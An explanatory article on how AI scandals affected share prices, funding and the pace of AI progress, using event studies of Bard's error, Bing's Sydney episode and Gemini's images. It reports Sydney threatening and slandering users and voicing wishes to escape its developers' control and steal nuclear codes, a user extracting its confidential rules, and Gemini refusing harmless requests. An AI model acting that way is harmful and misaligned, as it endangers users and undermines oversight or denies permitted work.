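# How AI scandals have affected investment and the pace of AI progress

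## How a scandal could slow AI progress, and how to tell whether it did

An AI scandal is an episode in which an AI system's behaviour or use draws wide public condemnation of the company behind it. Scandals have occurred steadily since late 2022, when chatbots and image generators came into wide public use. One chatbot threatened its users. People used image generators to make sexualised deepfakes (deepfakes are AI-made images, audio or video that falsely show a real person). In 2026 several AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction, broke into outside companies' systems. AI spending and the abilities of the models both grew very fast over the same years, but they might have grown even faster without the scandals.

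### Scandals and incidents

Researchers more often count AI incidents, which are events in a public database where an AI system led to harm. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of the term had emerged by July 2025. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drafted one for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, and it classes near misses separately as "hazards". But the public AI Incident Database accepts near misses as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to record public allegations without ruling on each one, and to ask whether the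 harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

These definitions don't depend on public anger, so scandals and incidents overlap only partly. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually not an incident under Atherton and McGregor's rules, even if newspapers mock the company for it. There are also far too many incidents for more than a few to become scandals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Human editors check the database's entries, which lean towards English-language and high-profile cases, while the OECD uses software that scans news in many languages. Both depend on journalists, and Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny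 and that the reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

### From public anger to slower progress

Condemnation affects a company's research only if someone with power over the company acts on it. Customers can cancel, investors can sell their shares or refuse new money, courts can award damages, and regulators can order changes. That action then has to leave the company with less money, delay its releases, or cut its compute, the computing power it uses to train and run models. Finally, the setback has to be large and lasting enough that frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, improve more slowly than they otherwise would have. A scandal's slowing effect is the difference between actual progress and the counterfactual, meaning the progress that would have happened without the scandal. Researchers can only estimate the counterfactual because nobody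 can observe it.

Scandals often fail to slow AI progress because many harms cost the company nothing. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made before and after them. For half the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish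 news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings covered no matching risk.

Investors can read about a harm in the newspaper, so a gap in the filings does not prove that they ignored it. But Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, examined four kinds of AI-risk news in the *Wall Street Journal* between 2016 and 2025 and found that only news about misinformation was reliably linked to US share returns.

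Even when someone responds to a scandal, the response may affect only the product. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses that news articles reported after AI incidents. They started with 9,705 database entries and found a response in about 6,900. Many responses came from outside the company, including lawsuits, fines and official investigations. Others were product restrictions, which limit something a company has already released. A company may switch off a feature, cap the length of conversations or withdraw from one country, as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy after a 2023 order from the Italian data protection authority.

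A product restriction does not by itself slow model development, because the people training the next model keep the same chips and deadline. A development delay means the company starts the next training run later, interrupts it, or gives it less compute. A restriction can lead to a delay if managers move researchers onto repairs, or if the lost revenue would have paid for training, but either claim needs its own evidence. Popchanovska and colleagues' scheme has 32 kinds of response, and none is devoted to delays in training a successor. This is limited evidence against such delays, because the articles they used show only what became public, and companies mostly keep retraining and internal decisions private.

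A scandal can also hurt one company without hurting the whole field. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes two cases from outside AI that show how news about one company can affect rivals differently. When the chipmaker Intel disclosed serious manufacturing delays in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its competitor AMD rose. When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly rose along with Biogen's, because Lilly was developing a similar drug whose chances now looked better.

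An AI scandal could help a company's rivals or hurt the whole industry. If users leave one chatbot for another, their money stays in the industry, and the rival can use it to train models. If a scandal convinces investors or legislators that all chatbots are dangerous, it hurts every developer. Trouble at a single company slows progress at the frontier only if that company is leading and the others cannot soon catch up.

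### Four things to trace

Four kinds of evidence are available for most cases: the share price, private funding, the release schedule and spending on compute.

A share price responds within minutes, and anyone can look it up. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so a fall after a scandal suggests that they now expect less or see more risk. The fall doesn't take cash from the company. When Alphabet's market value fell in February 2024, after Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people, its shareholders bore the loss and Alphabet had as much cash as before. A lower price hurts the company mainly when it wants to sell new shares, pay staff in shares or use them to buy another firm. The effect of an AI scandal is also harder to see in the share price of a company like Alphabet or Microsoft, because the price also reflects advertising, office software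 and many other businesses.

Private companies have no daily share price, so this measure can't be used for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, in nearly every episode since 2022. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that both had only just filed to go public in June 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, was days away from listing. Anthropic's shares began trading that November.

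For these companies, the nearest substitute is private funding: how much they raise and at what valuation. Unlike a rise in share price, a funding round gives the company money to spend on training. But rounds come months apart, and the parties negotiate in private. A valuation that doubles after a scandal might have tripled without it, and there is no public record of investors who quietly withdrew.

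The release schedule is the most direct measure of progress, but it is hard to interpret. Companies seldom publish their plans, so outsiders can recognise a delay only if the company had announced a date or an insider describes the change. Releases are also delayed for ordinary reasons, such as a disappointing training run or a shortage of chips. And a postponed launch does not necessarily mean slower research, because the company may already be training its next model.

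Compute spending is the slowest of the four to respond. Most of it appears in company accounts as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips). Companies report it quarterly but commit to it years ahead, so a scandal in March would hardly show in the June figures even if it had frightened the board. The totals also combine chips that train new models with chips that serve existing customers. A cancelled data centre would be strong evidence of a slowing effect if the company gave the scandal as its reason. An unchanged budget is decent evidence against a large effect on that company, but little evidence about a small one.

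### How an event study works

The share price is the only one of the four with a standard statistical method, the event study. An event study estimates how much of a price move is due to a piece of news, after removing the movement of the wider market. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the classic account. The method assumes that investors are rational enough for prices to absorb news almost at once.

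1. Fix the event date. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, define it as the day on which the market first learns the news.
2. Choose an event window of a few trading days and keep it as short as possible. It normally includes the day after the event, in case the news broke after the exchange had closed.
3. Take an earlier stretch of trading, for example the 120 days before the window, and measure how the share usually moves with the market. A regression, which fits a straight line to the daily returns, gives two numbers: *a*, the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and *b*, how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%.
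4. For each day in the window, subtract the expected return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return: **AR = R − (a + b·Rm)**, where R is the share's return that day and Rm is the market's.
5. Add up the daily results to get the cumulative abnormal return: **CAR = AR₀ + AR₁ + AR₂**, for a window of three days.
6. Compare the CAR with the share's ordinary fluctuations, to see whether chance alone could have produced it.

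Suppose that a scandal breaks at an invented company whose *a* is 0 and whose *b* is 1.5.

| Trading day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (news breaks) | −2% | −3% | −7% | −4% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | −2% | −2% |
| 2 | −2% | −3% | −2% | +1% |
| **Sum** | | **−6%** | **−11%** | **−5%** |

A newspaper would report that the share lost about 11% in three days. The market accounts for 6 points of that, which leaves a CAR of −5%. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the abnormal loss is roughly $50 billion.

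A CAR of −5% over three days may be due to chance. If this share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is about 3.5%, because it grows with the square root of the number of days. A move of at least 5% in either direction would then occur by chance about one time in seven. MacKinlay warns that tests on a single event are unlikely to be useful, which is why researchers average over many. In MacKinlay's example on company earnings, 238 disappointing announcements produced an average abnormal return of −0.68% on the day. That is too small to detect in one company's returns, but across 238 cases it was about seven times its standard error. A CAR for one AI scandal is therefore a rough estimate.

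### Where the estimates go wrong

Other news may arrive on the same day as the scandal. EventStudyTools, a website about event studies, advises researchers to remove or flag events whose windows contain other material news. That works in a large sample, but someone studying a single scandal can't remove the only case. The problem is worse when the scandal grows out of a product launch, because investors learn both that the public is angry and that the product may be worse than a rival's, and the news about the product can lower the share price by itself.

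It is also hard to date the start of a scandal. One may build over weeks of posts and articles before a major newspaper picks it up, and by then some investors have sold. Even with earnings, which have a fixed announcement day, MacKinlay found that shares with bad news coming had a cumulative abnormal return of −0.86% over the twenty trading days before the announcement. A window long enough to capture such early losses also picks up the effects of unrelated news.

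Share prices can also recover quickly. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied hacks and data breaches at North American companies and found an average three-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of about −0.8%. The result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the affected shares moving together and becoming more volatile around an incident. They also couldn't tell whether the losses reflected lasting damage or a temporary reaction. Even if a share regains its old price within a month, that doesn't show the damage was temporary, because other good news may have raised the price.

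Many researchers calculate a company's expected return from the market return and an index of the company's industry, but a scandal can also move that index by affecting rivals. Johannesson and colleagues point out that the company's abnormal loss looks too large if rivals gain from the bad news and raise the index, and too small if rivals suffer too and lower it. The second error matters more for the question of AI progress. When a scandal lowers every AI share, a researcher who uses an AI index as the benchmark subtracts the loss that would show harm to the whole field.

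There is no scandal-free AI industry to compare with the real one. Comparing companies helps only a little, because they compete for the same customers, staff and chips, and one developer's scandal can change another's fortunes. Comparing years requires guessing how fast the industry would otherwise have grown. If spending rose by 60% in a year when it would have risen by 65% without a scandal, the accounts would show rapid growth but not the missing 5 percentage points. Abnormal returns do not solve this problem, whatever window or index is used. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* explains that these returns describe how a price moved relative to a statistical benchmark, and that reading them as the effect of the event requires further assumptions. The most direct evidence that a scandal slowed progress is a training run, funding round or data centre that a company demonstrably planned,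 then postponed or dropped, with documents or witnesses linking the decision to the scandal.

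## The first chatbot launches: Galactica, Bard and Bing's Sydney, 2022 to 2023

### Google and Meta before ChatGPT

Google had a working chatbot, built on its LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) model, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google kept LaMDA largely inside the company, where staff had talked to internal chat tools during the pandemic. After ChatGPT became popular, employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving "more conservatively", according to a CNBC story that Newsio (2022) republished. Dean and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said a mistake would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers.

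These remarks only partly show that fear of scandal caused the delay. Dean also said the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout. The models made things up when unsure, and might tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs. A search company would have wanted to fix that even without the risk of a scandal. Both men were also answering staff who suspected a blunder, which gave them a reason to describe the delay as caution.

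Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter three years later, when he told a Stanford audience that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (*Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He was speaking with hindsight, but had little to gain from the admission. In the same answer, he said Google had also spent too little on the compute needed to scale up the transformer, the design behind nearly all later chatbots, after its researchers published it. He said this was because the company hadn't taken the work seriously enough.

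Fear of embarrassment delayed Google's chatbot, but the effect on research is less certain. A popular Google chatbot in 2021 would probably have drawn money and chips into the field sooner than ChatGPT did. If so, the fear slowed AI progress before LaMDA had caused any scandal as a public product.

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that Galactica would turn a line of text into a paper with references and formulas. The papers were often fluent nonsense, and users mocked them. The team paused the demo on 17 November, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). LeCun complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing it", MIT Technology Review reported in *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online*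 (2022). The magazine compared the episode with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours in 2016 because users had taught it to be racist.

Meta withdrew the Galactica demo but little else. The team kept offering the models to researchers who asked, and Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code. Three months after the withdrawal, Meta released LLaMA, a stronger general-purpose model, to researchers. Pulling the demo had no visible effect on Meta's model development.

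### ChatGPT and the cost of waiting

ChatGPT came out on 30 November, thirteen days after the Galactica team paused its demo, and it had the same weakness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users not to rely on it for anything important, but more than a million people signed up within days. Part of the difference in reception was that Altman called ChatGPT a preview, while LeCun had advertised Galactica as a writer of scientific papers.

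ChatGPT's success made it riskier for Google to delay releasing a chatbot, though a scandal could still do the company as much damage as before. Google's search business was worth $149 billion a year, and a chatbot that answered questions directly looked like the first serious threat to it in decades. The Deccan Herald reported that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019, returned in December for several meetings with executives and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. Google declared a "code red" over AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. It also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in a release.

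Meta workers also wanted AI products approved faster and were circulating memos urging this, according to a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. LeCun called BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released three months before ChatGPT, "boring" and blamed caution for its failure. On 2 February 2023 Pichai told investors that LaMDA would soon be part of Google's search engine, Fortune (2023) reported. Four days later Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA.

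Google's models were still unreliable after those ten weeks. Bard invented facts, as Dean had warned LaMDA would. But Google's managers had come to think that waiting was riskier than releasing an unreliable chatbot, and that decision was soon tested in public.

### Bard's wrong answer

Google's first advertisement for Bard was a short animation on Twitter in which a user asked what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google presented more of its AI work at an event in Paris.

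Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, on nearly three times the usual trading volume (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). They closed at $99.37, according to ForkLog's *Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a chatbot error*, down from about $108 the evening before. That fall of nearly 8% erased roughly $100 billion in market value. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1%. Alphabet tends to move a little more than the market, so its abnormal return was between −6% and −7%. Ordinary daily noise in the shares of a company that size is closer to 2%, so chance is a poor explanation. The shares lost about another 4% the next day.

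But the abnormal return reflects everything investors learned about Alphabet that Wednesday, not only the astronomy mistake. At the Paris presentation, Google didn't say how or when it would add Bard to its main search engine. Microsoft had held its own event the day before, and the public could already try its new version of Bing, which used OpenAI's technology. Investors already had other reasons to sell. Alphabet had just reported a disappointing quarter because advertisers were cutting back, and its shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, so recent buyers had profits to take.

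The analysts Reuters quoted talked mostly about Microsoft. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search, and that a scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and an embarrassing mistake. He was criticizing Google for being late rather than for releasing something dangerous. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both companies, said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's core business, but he thought the worry might be overblown because Bing was still far behind.

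A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the need for a rigorous testing process, which the company was starting that week with a group of outside testers (Bove, 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*). Pichai had promised a public release within a few weeks, and Bard opened in the US and Britain on 21 March, six weeks after the announcement. Newton and Roose said on their podcast that the early reviews were "not amazing".

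So the error did not visibly affect the release date. Inside the company, the pressure was to move faster. At a meeting in early March, employees questioned Pichai about Google's plans after what one report called a "demoralizing" demo, according to Mollman (2023). By early April the shares were back above their level before the advertisement, though other good news may have lifted them.

### What Sydney said

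Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February. Within days some of them found that it behaved strangely in long conversations and called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Fortune reported that the chatbot had already rattled users before the February launch.

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, persuaded Bing's chatbot to reveal what looked like its confidential rules, and posted them on Twitter. When he asked the chatbot five days later what it knew about him, it listed personal details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages. It told a journalist at The Verge, without evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft staff through their webcams. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users* (2023) described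 these exchanges. In a longer tirade at Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, the chatbot compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, who spent two hours with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how he asked about its rules, then introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and urged it to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it was tired of being controlled by the Bing team and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose pressed it on what it would do if it could do anything, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear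 access codes, and a safety filter then deleted the message.

After about an hour, the chatbot said its name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. Roose said he was happily married. It insisted that he wasn't, and that he and his wife had just had "a boring Valentine's Day dinner together". When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, then declared its love again.

Roose admitted that he had deliberately pushed Sydney out of its comfort zone, and said it had no means of doing the things it talked about. He still had trouble sleeping afterwards. The *Times* published his column on 16 February and put the story on its front page.

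### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft's executives treated the episode as useful testing. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that nobody could have discovered such things in a laboratory. Microsoft had already explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that the model could lose track of what it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions and tended to copy the tone of the person it was talking to. Testers had given 71% of the model's answers a thumbs up.

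On Friday 17 February, the day after the column, Microsoft limited chats to five turns (a question and a reply) per conversation and 50 turns a day. Microsoft said the great majority of users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began to refuse questions about itself and its rules.

Users complained about the cap, and Microsoft began to loosen it the following Tuesday. The company said that many testers wanted longer chats back and that it intended to restore them. The next increases came every week or two, based on the dates reported in Digital Trends (2023) and in Huculak (2023), *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*.

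| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft had said the trouble started at 15 questions in one conversation, and by 27 March the limit was higher than that. It still ruled out a two-hour session like Roose's, but few users would have noticed it.

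Microsoft kept expanding access to the chatbot. On 22 February, less than a week after imposing the cap, it added the chatbot to its phone apps and announced a version for Skype, as the Associated Press reported in *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023). More than a million people had tried it by then. In May, when it again opened Bing to more users, Microsoft (2023) described testing in public as critical to the product's success.

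OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable model then available to the public, on 14 March, four weeks after Roose's conversation. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing had been running on a version of GPT-4 all along, so the model behind the February threats to testers was now on general sale. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, so the Sydney episode came too late to slow the training. The episode could have delayed the release or work on a successor, but neither company has linked a delay to it.

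### Comparing the two share prices

Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% on the day it unveiled the new Bing. They later fell 4%, from about $269 at the close on 15 February, the day before Roose's column, to about $258 at the close on 17 February, the day Microsoft capped Bing chats. The S&P 500 fell a little under 2% over the same two days, so Microsoft's abnormal return was about −2%.

The unexplained 2% gap is large in dollar terms, about $40 billion for a company worth $2 trillion, but gaps of that size are common. If Microsoft's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.3% on an ordinary day, chance alone would produce a two-day move at least that large about one time in four. Von Hagen's and others' exchanges had also been circulating for days before the column, and the shares had risen during that time. By the end of March they were at about $288.

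Google lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made a mistake about a telescope, a drop that chance can't easily explain. Microsoft's loss after Sydney made threats, slandered people and declared its love was smaller, and chance explains it quite well. The usual interpretation is that investors were judging each company's competitive position. Google's error suggested that the leader in search was falling behind, while Sydney, despite its behaviour, came from the company that had released its chatbot first.

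On 13 February Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, showed that Bing had also made factual errors in its launch demonstration, including wrong figures in a summary of the clothing retailer Gap's quarterly results. The errors were of the same kind as Bard's and were made in the same sort of promotional event, one day apart. An investor who relied on Bing's figures could have lost money, a risk that Bard's error about a telescope did not pose. Newspapers reported Bing's errors widely on the 14th, and Microsoft's shares closed slightly up. This is partial evidence that investors were not punishing false answers in themselves, since Microsoft should then have lost value too.

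The share prices on 8 February support the competitive reading less than they first seem to. Coulter and Bensinger reported that Microsoft rose by around 3% while Alphabet was falling, as one would expect if investors were moving money from the loser of a race to the winner, but Microsoft had lost that gain by the close.

Another explanation doesn't depend on who was ahead. Google handled at least 90% of searches and earned most of its money from them, while Bing was a small part of Microsoft, which relied on office software and cloud computing. Any doubt about chatbots and search would therefore hurt Alphabet more, whichever company had caused it. Microsoft's investors also had less reason to care how Bing behaved. Dean's argument from December supports this explanation, because people expected Google's answers to be right and a wrong one damaged the reliability Google was selling.

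Sydney may even have impressed some investors. Ben Thompson, author of a widely read newsletter on the technology business, called it "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". A chatbot that could unsettle an experienced columnist was clearly powerful, and Microsoft had shown that it could restrain it overnight by limiting the length of chats.

With only two companies to compare over one fortnight, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the race and how much from Google's dependence on search. The same is true of Alphabet's second AI-related fall, over Gemini's historical images in 2024. Under either explanation, the size of the loss had little to do with how badly the chatbot had behaved. An executive who watched both cases would have concluded that launching late was more dangerous than an embarrassing launch, and Google's later conduct fits that. In 2024,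 after Google's AI search summaries had given a run of absurd answers, its head of search, Liz Reid, told staff that occasional problems wouldn't hold back new features, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Eighteen months earlier, Dean had given the risk of such problems as a reason to wait.

### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. If companies had complied because of Sydney, this would have been the period's strongest case of a scandal delaying AI development.

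The link to Sydney is weak, because the letter never mentions Sydney or Bing. It warns of a race between laboratories that nobody could control, and of machines that might take over jobs, spread propaganda or escape human direction. Its threshold was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, and that release is a much more likely immediate cause of the letter.

Sydney probably made people more receptive to the March letter. In February Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot" and that the race would produce more systems like it. Von Hagen said that people who used to dismiss such warnings as science fiction were paying attention now that the problem was in a consumer product. Some of them may well have signed the letter because of Sydney. But these remarks are about the public mood, and the letter would very likely have appeared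 without Sydney.

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, which met part of the demand, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail and didn't present the delay as a concession. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and in July Anthropic released Claude 2. The letter had called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause, but no government did. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law did cite the letter in April, when they called for an international summit on AI.

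Musk had incorporated xAI in the same month that he signed, and it released Grok that November.

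## Gemini's historical images, 2024

At the start of February 2024 Google gave its Bard chatbot an image generator that could draw people. Later that month it renamed the chatbot Gemini, after the family of models that now ran it. Within three weeks of the image generator's launch, the tool had caused a scandal, and Alphabet's shares soon fell sharply over an AI product for the second time.

### What the generator drew, and why

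On 21 February, social media users began posting Gemini pictures of America's Founding Fathers as Black. Other pictures showed a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. When people asked for pictures of white people, the chatbot often refused, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that a former Google engineer called it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist".

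Google announced on Thursday morning that it was pausing Gemini's ability to generate images of people and would soon release a better version. Gemini could still generate images without people in them.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. He added that because Google has users all over the world, it wanted a request for football players to produce people of several ethnicities. In many of the large image collections used in AI research, most of the people are white and most of the doctors are men, so a generator trained on them tends to repeat the pattern unless its developers correct for it.

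In its correction, Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people but did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as a picture of a particular historical group. Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

The scandal arose because Google, trying to prevent a different one, had restrained Gemini clumsily. Microsoft's problem with Sydney had been too little restraint. Critics wanted Google to correct Gemini's tuning, and slowing work on the underlying models would not have addressed their complaint.

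The criticism soon spread to Gemini's written answers. Musk shared a screenshot in which Gemini wrote that it was "difficult to say" whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. On 27 February Pichai told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, a better launch process and more testing.

### How much value Alphabet lost

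Investors hardly reacted at first. Alphabet's shares closed at $142.55 on the day the pictures spread, $144.09 on the day of the pause and $143.96 that Friday, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). On Monday 26 February they fell 4.4% to $137.57, their second-worst day between late January and late April.

News reports put the loss at $70 billion to $97 billion, mostly because they measured it over different periods. The lowest figure comes from BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*, published while the market was still open on Monday. Bloomberg's Jeran Wittenstein and Ryan Vlastelica put the full-day loss at $80 billion in an analysis that TechCentral republished. ITPro's *Sundar Pichai could be on the ropes at Google* (2024) gave about $90 billion for the "tail end of February". The highest figure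 is in Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, which used Dow Jones data to measure the loss since the pause.

| Period | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Monday 26 February, during trading | more than $70 billion |
| Monday 26 February, full day | $80 billion |
| "Tail end of February" | about $90 billion |
| Close on 22 February to close on 28 February | $96.9 billion |

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2024) lists about 12.36 billion shares. Each lost $6.39 over the full day on Monday, for a total loss of about $79 billion.

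None of these figures allows for the movement of the wider market. The Dow Jones data make a rough correction possible. Alphabet fell 5.4% in the days after the pause, from a value of $1.798 trillion, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 0.6%. The simplest assumption is that Alphabet would otherwise have moved exactly with the index (*a* = 0 and *b* = 1 in the formula for abnormal returns):

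**CAR = −5.4% − (−0.6%) = −4.8%**

**4.8% × $1.798 trillion ≈ $86 billion**

A different *b* would barely change the answer, because the index moved little. The S&P 500 fell 0.3%, and using it as the index instead gives −5.1%.

The choice of starting day matters more. MarketBeat's prices show that the 5.4% fall is measured from Thursday's close, so it leaves out Thursday, the day of the pause. The Nasdaq rose 2.96% that day after the chipmaker Nvidia reported excellent results, according to NBC San Diego's *S&P 500 closes at a fresh record, Nasdaq jumps nearly 3%*, but Alphabet rose only 1.08%. Including Thursday makes the abnormal return about −6.7%, or nearly $120 billion. Some of Thursday's gap may be an early reaction to the scandal, but more of it is probably due to Nvidia, whose results helped chip companies far more than Google.

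Chance could also explain the gap. If Alphabet's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over the four days from Friday to Wednesday is 3%. A gap of at least 4.8 points would then occur by chance about one time in nine. Monday's fall is harder to attribute to chance, because the S&P 500 lost less than half a percent that day and a gap of 4 points would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. But singling out Monday afterwards as the worst of the four days makes its fall look more unusual than it was.

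It is also unclear which news investors were reacting to. Both the pictures and the pause were public by Thursday morning, yet Alphabet's shares were flat on Friday. By Monday, critics had spent the weekend adding to the criticism, and at least one analyst had warned clients about Google's AI. Investors may have been slow to see that the scandal mattered, or they may have sold because others had begun to say Google was losing the AI race. The $86 billion is therefore best read as the loss in the week of the scandal, and it is uncertain how much of that loss the images caused.

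### What the analysts thought

Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned that problems like these could feed a view of Google as "an unreliable source for AI". He argued that people were about to change how they searched, and that rivals would gain even more if many users came to worry about Google's mistakes and bias. Tom Graff, the chief investment officer of Facet, called the risk of Alphabet falling behind "a clear and present danger". He thought the possible damage was so large that investors could not price it.

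Both men worried more about Google's search business, which analysts expected to bring in nearly $200 billion that year, than about fines, lawsuits or angry politicians. Wittenstein and Vlastelica thought Microsoft's shares had held up through its own AI controversies because Bing handled only about 3.4% of worldwide searches, which left Microsoft "nowhere to go but up". That supports the explanation based on Google's dependence on search.

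Mark Shmulik of Bernstein felt compelled to defend Alphabet, although he wasn't recommending the shares. He compared Google since ChatGPT's release to a bodybuilder who has been told his muscles are all show and keeps picking fights and losing them. But he expected Google to be in the best position once people trusted AI answers, because it could show those answers next to ordinary search results. The shares were also cheap, at about 19 times expected profits, the lowest ratio among the biggest US technology companies. Reitzes replied that they were "cheap for a reason".

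### The recovery

The shares kept falling for another week, to $131.40 on 6 March, 9% below their close on the day of the pause. On 14 March they closed at $143.10, just above their level before the pause. On 18 March they jumped 4.6% to $147.68, above all their closes from the week of the scandal in February, after Bloomberg reported that Apple was talking to Google about building Gemini into the iPhone.

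The recovery had taken three weeks from the Monday fall. The S&P 500 had risen only about 1% in that time, so the wider market doesn't explain the recovery. The news behind the final jump also fits the analysts' concerns. Google had not yet brought back images of people, but Apple's interest suggested that Gemini was competitive.

Alphabet's shares made a larger gain of 10% on 26 April, the day after it reported its first-quarter results, and its market value closed above $2 trillion for the first time, according to The Edge Malaysia. Investors liked the growth in cloud computing, a new dividend and a plan to buy back $70 billion of shares. The gain added almost $200 billion to Alphabet's value, more than twice the estimated loss from the week of the scandal. Two years later, Alphabet was worth $4.4 trillion, according to *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings* (Liedtke, 2026).

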